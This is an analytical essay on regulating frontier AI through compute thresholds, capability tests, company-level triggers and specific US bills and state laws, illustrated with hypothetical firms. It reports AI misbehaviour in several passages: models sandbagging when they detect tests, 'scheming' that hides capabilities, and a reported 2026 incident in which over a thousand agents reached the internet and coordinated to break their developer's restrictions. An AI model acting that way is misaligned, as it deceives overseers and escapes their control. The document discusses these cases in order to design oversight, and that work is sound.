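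Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first would cover any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, which would include Birch under all three measures. The second would divide the threshold by ten for models built this way. This would lower the EU's threshold to 10^24, which would cover Birch, and the American one to 10^25, which would not.

The teacher-based remedy would also cover a hospital that trains a tiny email-sorting model on a frontier model's answers. The Commission's decision not to count the teacher's training compute avoids that result, and developers don't have to find out how other companies trained their models. But it also means Birch has no systemic-risk duties for its model unless the Commission designates the model.

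An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Legislators replaced this test with fixed thresholds. The original test would have still covered equally capable models as better methods reduced the computing power needed to train them, but developers would have had to predict their models' scores before knowing whether the law applied.

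### Changing the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that seemed to be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the coming months.

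Better training methods give officials a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing gives them a reason to raise it. If computing gets cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost a little over $3 million now.

One solution is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of that run's compute, and they estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest model would fall below the threshold in about 20 months, though it would be no less dangerous. A moving threshold suits a law about unfamiliar abilities in the most advanced models, but not one about help with biological weapons, because an older model can still provide that help.

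The Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the year's priorities, according to an internal note. By April, Bertuzzi wrote, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Developers want to know the rule before they spend millions on a run, and an annual revision that applied only to runs starting after a set date would mostly address that concern. Bommasani and colleagues would also let officials replace training compute as the measure, which matters more if inference keeps replacing some of the work done in training.

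Some critics think any compute threshold invites evasion. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives developers another reason to find ways of using less compute. That is true, but this incentive is probably small compared with the money they already save by using less.

### A first filter or the whole test

The harm from a badly placed threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the developer only has to notify officials and run tests, wrongly including a harmless model creates some paperwork and takes staff time. If crossing the threshold means a ban or a long wait for approval, the same mistake could end a useful project. Heim and Koessler would therefore use crude measures to trigger only light duties, and reserve burdensome ones for models that later tests show to be dangerous. They would let regulators require some precautions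 from the start, such as strong security for the weights, if the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

Regulating by computing power works well in Alder's case. Officials hear about its model before training starts, which gives them months to prepare if they fear the company could lose control of it. Testing can later show that some precautions aren't needed.

It doesn't help with Birch, because a model that never crosses the threshold never reaches the later tests. The EU could still use its power to designate models, but somebody would have to notice Birch first. That could be the scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to dangerous models, or Alder, whose records would show a single customer buying 100 billion tokens of answers.

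## Regulating models by what they can do

Birch's model scores almost as well as Alder's on biology tests, so a law based on those scores would cover both companies, however little computation Birch had used. Regulating by capability is appealing because it targets the dangerous ability itself, or something much closer to it than a count of operations.

A legislature that wants to regulate models by what they can do has to name an ability, choose a test for it, set a score that counts as too high, and decide what happens to a model that reaches it. The consequence might apply to release, further training or both.

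### Drawing the line

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that gives amateurs too much help in growing a dangerous virus. To test a model, researchers recruit 200 people with a little biology training and give them a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Twenty people in the first group finish the task and 35 in the second, so the model seems to add 15 percentage points, more than the 10 the law allows.

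With groups that small, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points. To be confident that the true effect exceeds 10 points when the measured effect is 15, the researchers would need about 600 people in each group. A trial that large takes money and time, and the law has to specify whether the developer can sell the model in the meantime. A written virology exam is far cheaper, but a model can answer the questions correctly without being much help in a laboratory.

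Even if tests could measure a model's abilities perfectly, banning a dangerous ability would also block its beneficial uses, a problem that chip rules share. The skill that helps someone grow a dangerous virus also helps a vaccine researcher, and a model that can break into computers can find the security holes that a hospital needs to patch.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious capability rule so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published before the bill, defined superintelligence in two ways. The first was a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second was a system that can plan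 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the U.S. government.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrower first definition in the bill's text as introduced, covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because today's models arguably already match an average adult across a broad range of mental tasks, but they don't beat the best experts in most of them. It is unclear from accounts of the bill whether "human performance" means that of an average adult or an expert.

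The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside a company.

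A separate part of the bill pauses work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, so the bill still relies on training compute. By the estimates given earlier, a run of that size now costs a little over $3 million, so the pause would stop even developers well behind the frontier. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Few agencies are ever fully staffed, and a president could prolong the pause by leaving jobs unfilled. Afterward, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

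People who broke the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that normally means forced dissolution.

### Would it ban today's models?

The best evidence that the bill would cover today's models comes from its sponsors. As Reason points out, their announcement of the bill described today's models as able to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Combined with the ban on possession, that would make it a crime to keep using systems that millions of people now use at work.

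The sponsors' words are campaign language, so the statutory wording is worth testing against a measurement. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for more than half of the increase, so the pace without AI would have been below 1.5. AI therefore sped up progress by at least a third and perhaps by as much as 100 percent.

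A court could decide either way on whether a third counts as "greatly". The bill also covers a system that can "automate" the process, without a qualifier like "greatly". Coding agents already carry out some steps of AI research without help, so a court would have to decide how many steps a system must carry out to count as automating the process.

The traits involving deception and self-modification are even harder to define narrowly. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a coding agent that edits its own instruction file changes how it functions. Prosecutors would ignore the poker program, but the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. An engineer who suspected that a model had a listed trait and kept working on it would therefore be taking a serious risk.

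Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. That answers a worry about the pause, which has a compute threshold, but not the criticism of the precursor list, since a smaller model can have a listed trait. A stronger reply to that criticism is that the sponsors think some current models *should* be illegal as they stand. Their summary has the new department supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that they expect developers to alter models rather than simply delete them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said they would stop or pause development in some circumstances if safety fell behind. But if the aim is to remove abilities, the bill should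 give developers time to do it before the criminal penalties apply.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse in January 2027 with the current Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The existing bill uses that term once without defining it, so the skinny bill will need a definition that distinguishes this feedback loop from an engineer using a coding assistant.

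British lawmakers have a similar proposal, a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Testing without a pass mark

Senator Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, takes almost the opposite approach. He introduced it in September 2025 with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor. It would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment.

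The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to take part in its testing program and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Testers would attack the models at least as hard as criminals are likely to. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, they would look for loss of control, help with weapons, and "scheming behavior", which includes hiding true capabilities. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, possibly including licensing. It would also prepare options, including nationalization, for use if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

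Under the bill, a developer must cooperate with the program before releasing a model, but may then release it whatever the tests show. If the department found that Alder's model gave serious help with biological weapons, Alder would receive a formal report and could start selling the model the next day.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
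| Trigger | Listed abilities; 10^25 operations for the pause | More than 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Do not develop, possess, fund or deploy | Join federal testing and hand over materials |
| Model found to have a dangerous ability | Illegal | Legal to release if the developer cooperated |
| Use inside the company | Banned | Testing applies, but not the ban on release |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution | At least $1 million a day |

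Hawley's bill is easier to defend as a first step. Officials don't yet have agreed tests for most of the abilities on the Sanders list, and a few years of results would show where they could set limits. During those years, though, nobody would have clear authority to stop a release. A compromise would keep the testing program and let the department delay a release for a fixed period, say 60 days, when a test result alarmed officials.

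### Control over release in practice

The federal government has already tried to control models directly, without a new statute. The diffusion rule of January 2025, better known for limiting chip exports, also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open ones, because a foreign buyer could download something as good. The rule covered exporting the weights, so foreign customers could still use closed models over the internet. Like the country limits on chips, the weight controls never had a practical effect.

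On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the order could not have done so, because it invokes no statute that would authorize mandatory licensing.

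Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a company with millions of users can't easily check everyone's nationality. That probably explains why Americans lost access too.

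Later in June, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. RANE also warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a voluntary order had become involuntary licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) likewise called it a de facto licensing system. The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but had not published it. Conner could not establish which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether companies could still share models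 with foreign governments.

Officials regulated the model by capability, imposing a consequence because they worried about what it could do, but they published neither a test nor a threshold. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and a rival or a court can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and included the suspicion that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than the model's danger. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

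The episode showed that the government can take a closed model off the market within days. Critics of that approach disagree about what should replace it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* opposes licensing altogether, because approval systems tend to end up protecting established companies. That danger is real if every developer has to wait for approval, but much smaller if the rule covers only models that do badly on a published test.

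### Perplexity as a measure of progress

A law could also cap a model's general ability instead of listing particular abilities. It would then need a single number that tracks general ability, and one candidate is perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the measure combines the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

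> perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 would have a perplexity of about 2.4, and perfect prediction would give 1. Perplexity is the loss that developers already track, expressed on a different scale.

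A developer can calculate perplexity within minutes at any point in training, using text the model has never seen. Perplexity also reflects improvements in data and methods, which a count of operations does not.

But a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, and it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the limit could stop pretraining and use its chips for reinforcement learning.

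The measure is also easy to manipulate, because a developer can change how the software cuts text into tokens. If the four words above became eight tokens with the same combined probability of 1/256, the perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, though the model would be no better. A developer that wanted its model to look less advanced would use longer tokens. Measuring per character prevents this, and an outside body could keep the test text secret, but neither fixes the problem with reinforcement learning.

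Perplexity is therefore a poor basis for a binding limit, but it would still be useful as one of several published indicators because it would show an acceleration early. It measures general ability, however, so a specialized model like Birch's could be good at virology despite an unremarkable perplexity.

### What a test can miss

Some models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. Such a model might do badly on purpose, which would undermine a rule based on capabilities. Testers can make the test look like ordinary work, as in the blind evaluations Hawley's bill proposes. They can also train a copy of the model further on the task. If the copy's score jumps after a few examples, the model probably had the ability already.

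Even when a model does not deliberately underperform, a high score proves that it has an ability, while a low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools. Users will keep looking for these after the release. Regulators can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level they consider dangerous and by repeating the tests on models already in service, though they will then hold back some harmless models.

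A test before release also comes too late if thieves copy the weights during training or the model does its damage inside the company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out, and a rule that applies at release would not have covered the incident.

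A law could require tests during training. Suppose Alder tests a saved copy of its model every 20 days during its 99-day run, and the results take a week. If the model gains an ability on day 21, the day-40 test would be the first to detect it, and Alder would learn of it on day 47. That 26-day gap is much shorter than if Alder waited until the end of the run to test. More frequent tests would shorten the gap but cost more. Alder would still need strong security from the first day, before any test could show whether the model required it.

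Capability rules can also reward developers for not testing their models, because a developer has to stop work only if it finds a forbidden ability. The Sanders bill punishes recklessness, but this reduces the reward only a little, because prosecutors would have to show that someone was aware of the risk. Requiring tests by someone outside the company would be better. But that requirement needs its own trigger, which can't be the test result. Hawley's bill uses 10^26 operations, so Birch again isn't covered. The law could also let an agency demand tests of any model when it has specific grounds for concern, such as a high public score in biology.

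### Weights that nobody can recall

Commerce's order could cut off access to Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have applied only to the company's own copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish and that export controls can work only at certain points in the process.

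The test before release is the last one that can change the outcome for an open-weight model, and it has to be harder than the test for a closed one. Because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, testers should ignore its refusals to discuss viruses and measure what it can do after a capable user has spent some time and money altering it. A closed model with the same ability might reasonably pass, since its developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Hawley's bill counts open publication as deployment, so it would at least require developers to cooperate with the testers first. The Sanders bill's ban on possession would extend to everyone who had downloaded a model with a listed trait, which no police force could enforce.

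American law may not allow much more. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. That would probably mean a published standard, a quick decision and a prompt appeal to a judge, all of which were missing in June 2026.

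Strict rules on open release also hinder safety research, because outside researchers need model weights to study how models fail. Small companies rely on open weights to avoid depending on a few large suppliers. A rule in one country stops only that country's developers. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, so an American test would not delay their release, though it could still keep a more dangerous American model from being released openly.

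## Regulating the companies that develop frontier models

Some lawmakers and scholars want rules that cover a developer's conduct as a whole, because testing a model can't reveal every failure by the company. In an incident that came to light in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Tests of the model might have shown that the agents could get online, but they could not have revealed the delay, which depended on the company's own monitoring.

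### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for regulating the companies that develop frontier models in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does, whatever models it has. A developer might let spies steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to catch such problems. It might also own two models that are fairly safe separately but dangerous together, such as a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of viruses and a weak model trained on unpublished virus data.

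Another premise of the argument for regulating companies is that they change more slowly than models. Developers constantly update, combine and extend their models, so a rule that applies to each "new" model has to define "new". A rule on the company needs no such definition, because it could require the developer to report at regular intervals any major abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling, and to report big decisions as they came up.

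Ball and Ramakrishnan use financial regulation as their precedent. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, which makes sense because drug development is slow and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's products, since its safety depends on constant monitoring by the company that runs it.

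They also argue that nobody yet knows which abilities will prove dangerous or how to measure them, so an early law should mainly help the public find out. That is a reason to regulate the companies, which hold the evidence, without waiting for agreement on what counts as a dangerous model.

The paper derives a spending threshold from these premises. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. According to the paper, the frontier would probably include five to ten American firms. A legislature could change the amount or count only spending on compute. The paper doesn't choose among the possible duties, which could range from publishing some information to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

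The claim about where risk lies is convincing, but it supports only company-wide *duties*. A law can impose those on any firm that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. The case for a spending trigger depends on companies changing slowly and on the problems with counting compute described earlier.

The banking precedent also has weaknesses. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $200 billion when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen problems there but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Even a good threshold needs supervisors who are willing to act, and companies near the threshold will lobby to raise it.

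### Two objections

One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan raise to their own proposal is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. They reply that the law already treats firms under common control as one.

Combining the spending of companies under common control works for subsidiaries but less well for partners. A lab might spend $600 million a year while an independent cloud company spends another $600 million generating training data for it in exchange for a share of future sales. Neither controls the other, so their spending would not be combined, and neither would reach a $1 billion threshold. A statute could instead count whatever anyone spends on a developer's behalf, including computing time given in place of cash.

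The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small for the rule to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading firms would still pose their own risks, so a law covering them would be necessary anyway. They admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from models outside the law. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so Ball and Ramakrishnan favor spending heavily to protect infrastructure.

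This objection has become more pressing since they wrote. Open-weight models and distillation now let small firms follow the leaders closely, so a rule on the biggest spenders may give some months of warning about an ability that helps with biological weapons, but it can't contain that ability for long. The reply is much stronger when the danger is a developer losing control of its own model, because the companies the rule covers have the most capable systems.

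### What lawmakers have written

California's SB 53 was the first American statute of this kind. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three in June 2026, but it had become law by August.

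All three require large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework explains how the company measures catastrophic risk, what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level, how it protects its model weights and how it decides whether to use a model internally. Illinois added outside audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the main distinguishing feature of the state's bill.

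Congress has been working on a federal version. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that provision. On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a heavily rewritten version of the draft's safety provisions as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

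The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It becomes "large" if it also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, and "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These figures include affiliates' revenue and spending.

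Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group ARI published in August 2026. It also contains ARI's own detailed blueprint.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Model above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
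| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | Similar to California's | Same, but report within 72 hours; file ownership details | State officials | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Similar to California's | Same as New York's, plus outside audits | State officials and auditors | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Model above 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue; more duties above $500 million | Framework; report within 15 days; assessment every six months | Licensed private verifiers; federal and state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day |
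| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Model above 10^26 FLOP; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Framework and yearly audit for large firms; assessment every six months for very large ones | Auditors, licensed verifiers, Commerce Department, attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| ARI blueprint (proposal) | Model above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Framework that meets federal minimum standards; quarterly reports on automated AI research | Federal examiners, later joined by private verifiers | Left to Congress |

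Almost every duty in the table applies to a company, but every trigger depends first on a model. The FRONTIER Act considers spending only for companies that have already passed the compute threshold, although Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored it, praised it for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". A developer that spent $5 billion a year on large teams of smaller models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, would have no duties under any of the six, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it.

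The FRONTIER Act is still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Like the Sanders bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

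### Four firms, two triggers

Adding two companies to the earlier example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Alder is now one of the richest companies in the industry, and Birch is still the small firm that distilled Alder's model. The first new company, Elm, is a lab with famous founders and wealthy investors, but it hasn't sold anything yet. The second, Larch, is based abroad, has no American office and publishes the weights of its models.

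| | Alder | Elm | Birch | Larch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| AI spending last year | $15 billion | $6 billion | $40 million | $1.2 billion |
| AI spending over three years | $30 billion | $12 billion | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Revenue over three years | $60 billion | None | $30 million | $300 million |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered on paper |
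| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Lowest tier | Not covered | Large on paper |

The two triggers give the most different results for Elm. It has trained the biggest model of the four, but it has no revenue, so it remains in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. It has to report serious incidents and publish a report on each model it releases. It doesn't need a framework, an audit or a verifier, and if it only uses its model internally, it doesn't have to publish anything. California's heavier duties would not apply to Elm either.

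King, who supports the bill, noticed this gap and suggests making a developer "very large" if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would cover Elm, but it would also put a supermarket chain in the top tier if the chain trained a single model of 10^26 FLOP, which might now cost about $35 million. Dropping the revenue test would be simpler. Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, and a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an assessment.

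Neither trigger covers Birch. King would let the Commerce Department add models that score high enough on official tests of dangerous ability, which could cover Birch if somebody tested its model. By contrast, the bill as written lets the department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but never lower them, even as better training methods shrink the law's coverage.

### Reading the accounts

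A company's spending is easier to check than a model's abilities, because accountants already audit it. But accounts don't usually separate the cost of building models from the cost of running them.

Suppose a company pays $3 billion for chips and uses 30 percent of their time for training and research and the rest for answering customers' questions. Under the FRONTIER Act, about $900 million would count as AI development spending, which is below the $1 billion threshold. At 34 percent, it would be $1.02 billion. Because the calculation depends on the company's own usage logs, an inspector needs access to those as well as the accounts.

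The bill does close another loophole. Companies normally spread the cost of chips over several years in their accounts, which would make spending look smaller in any one period. The bill instead counts what a company pays or owes, however its accountants record it.

The definition of an affiliate seems to have created another loophole. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or that another company controls in that way. Taken literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common kind. A court would probably reject that reading, but Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on the definition to answer the objection that developers could avoid regulation by splitting into several companies. Congress could close the loophole by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

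Employees are another source of information, and often the only one for things that don't appear in any log. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Great American AI Act draft would have given workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back, with double back pay. The FRONTIER Act has no such section. It lets anyone confidentially report an incident to the Commerce Department, but an engineer who does so would have to rely on other laws for protection from retaliation. California and Illinois provide that protection, and also require developers to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

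### Models that never leave the building

Duties on developers are most clearly better than rules on release when a developer uses a model only internally. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model internally, and the developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use every three months.

Whether a law would cover the July 2026 incident depends on how it defines a safety incident. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced system recently "broke out of its own developer's testing environment". Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The Future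 of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally require actual harm. They make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, so whether the actions of OpenAI's agents would have counted as an incident in California might depend on whether breaking the company's restrictions involved deception.

The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. If a company takes two weeks to notice that its agents have escaped and then has 72 hours to report it, officials learn about the escape after about 17 days. Under California's 15-day deadline, they would learn after about four weeks. Getting the company to notice sooner helps more than shortening the reporting deadline, and an audit of its monitoring might speed up detection.

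None of the statutes or bills in the table specifically requires developers to report on automated AI research. ARI proposes adding this requirement, modeled on the reports that listed companies file with securities regulators. Developers would report every quarter how much of their computing power went to autonomous research and what share of the results a person had checked. They would also report any major change within four business days.

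Measuring the share of work that people check is a good idea because it shows when supervision has become a formality. If Alder's agents propose 10,000 changes to its training software each week and a careful review of each takes half an hour, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or the full-time work of 125 people. If ten people review them, officials know that at least nine in ten changes get no careful check. A company could still report a quick click on "approve" as a review, so ARI would also require developers to meet a fixed test of whether reviewers had the time and information to judge what they approved.

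ARI gives three reasons for singling out this kind of work. It could speed up every other danger, it reduces human oversight as it grows, and the companies that currently hold the evidence about it have reasons to keep that evidence private. The reports would be confidential, but they would describe the most valuable research in the industry, so the office that stored them would become an obvious target for spies.

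### Following a framework the company can change

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks, which companies revised both before and after California's law took effect. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures in place.

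The same month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. The allegation is unproven, but the dispute shows an awkward feature of this kind of law, which is that the company writes the rule it has to obey and can plausibly say what the rule was supposed to mean.

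Under California's law, a company that ignores its framework now faces a lawsuit rather than just embarrassment. It also has to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it drops a commitment. The law doesn't prevent such changes, and it may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since breaking a vague commitment is hard to prove.

The federal proposals would set minimum standards. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write basic requirements for frameworks and update them. ARI would go further and never let the public's margin of safety fall below the level set in the previous cycle, although technical requirements could be relaxed if safety methods improved. This rule would stop companies from weakening their commitments together. It would also make early mistakes harder to undo, so the first standards should cover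 only what regulators understand well.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework or whether the framework is good enough. Suppose Alder's framework allows it to release any model that scores below 90 percent on a virology exam, and a new model scores 89 percent. The model would pass a compliance audit, but an auditor checking the framework's adequacy might say that 89 percent is far too high to release.

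Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers need the compliance audit once a year. Very large developers also need an adequacy assessment at least every six months from an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier can see unredacted records and sends its report to the company and the department at the same time. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough.

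The bill doesn't clearly specify what happens if a company's response is inadequate. It fines companies that deny access or fail to respond, but it sets no separate fine for an inadequate response. A redacted version of the verifier's criticism would become public, and regulations might add stronger consequences. Otherwise, the company could carry on until the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

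The verifier also has to make a judgment that looks more political than technical. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would therefore decide for the whole country whether possible cures for disease outweigh possible mass deaths. ARI would let private firms check compliance but would never let them judge whether mitigation is adequate, which seems the better division of work.

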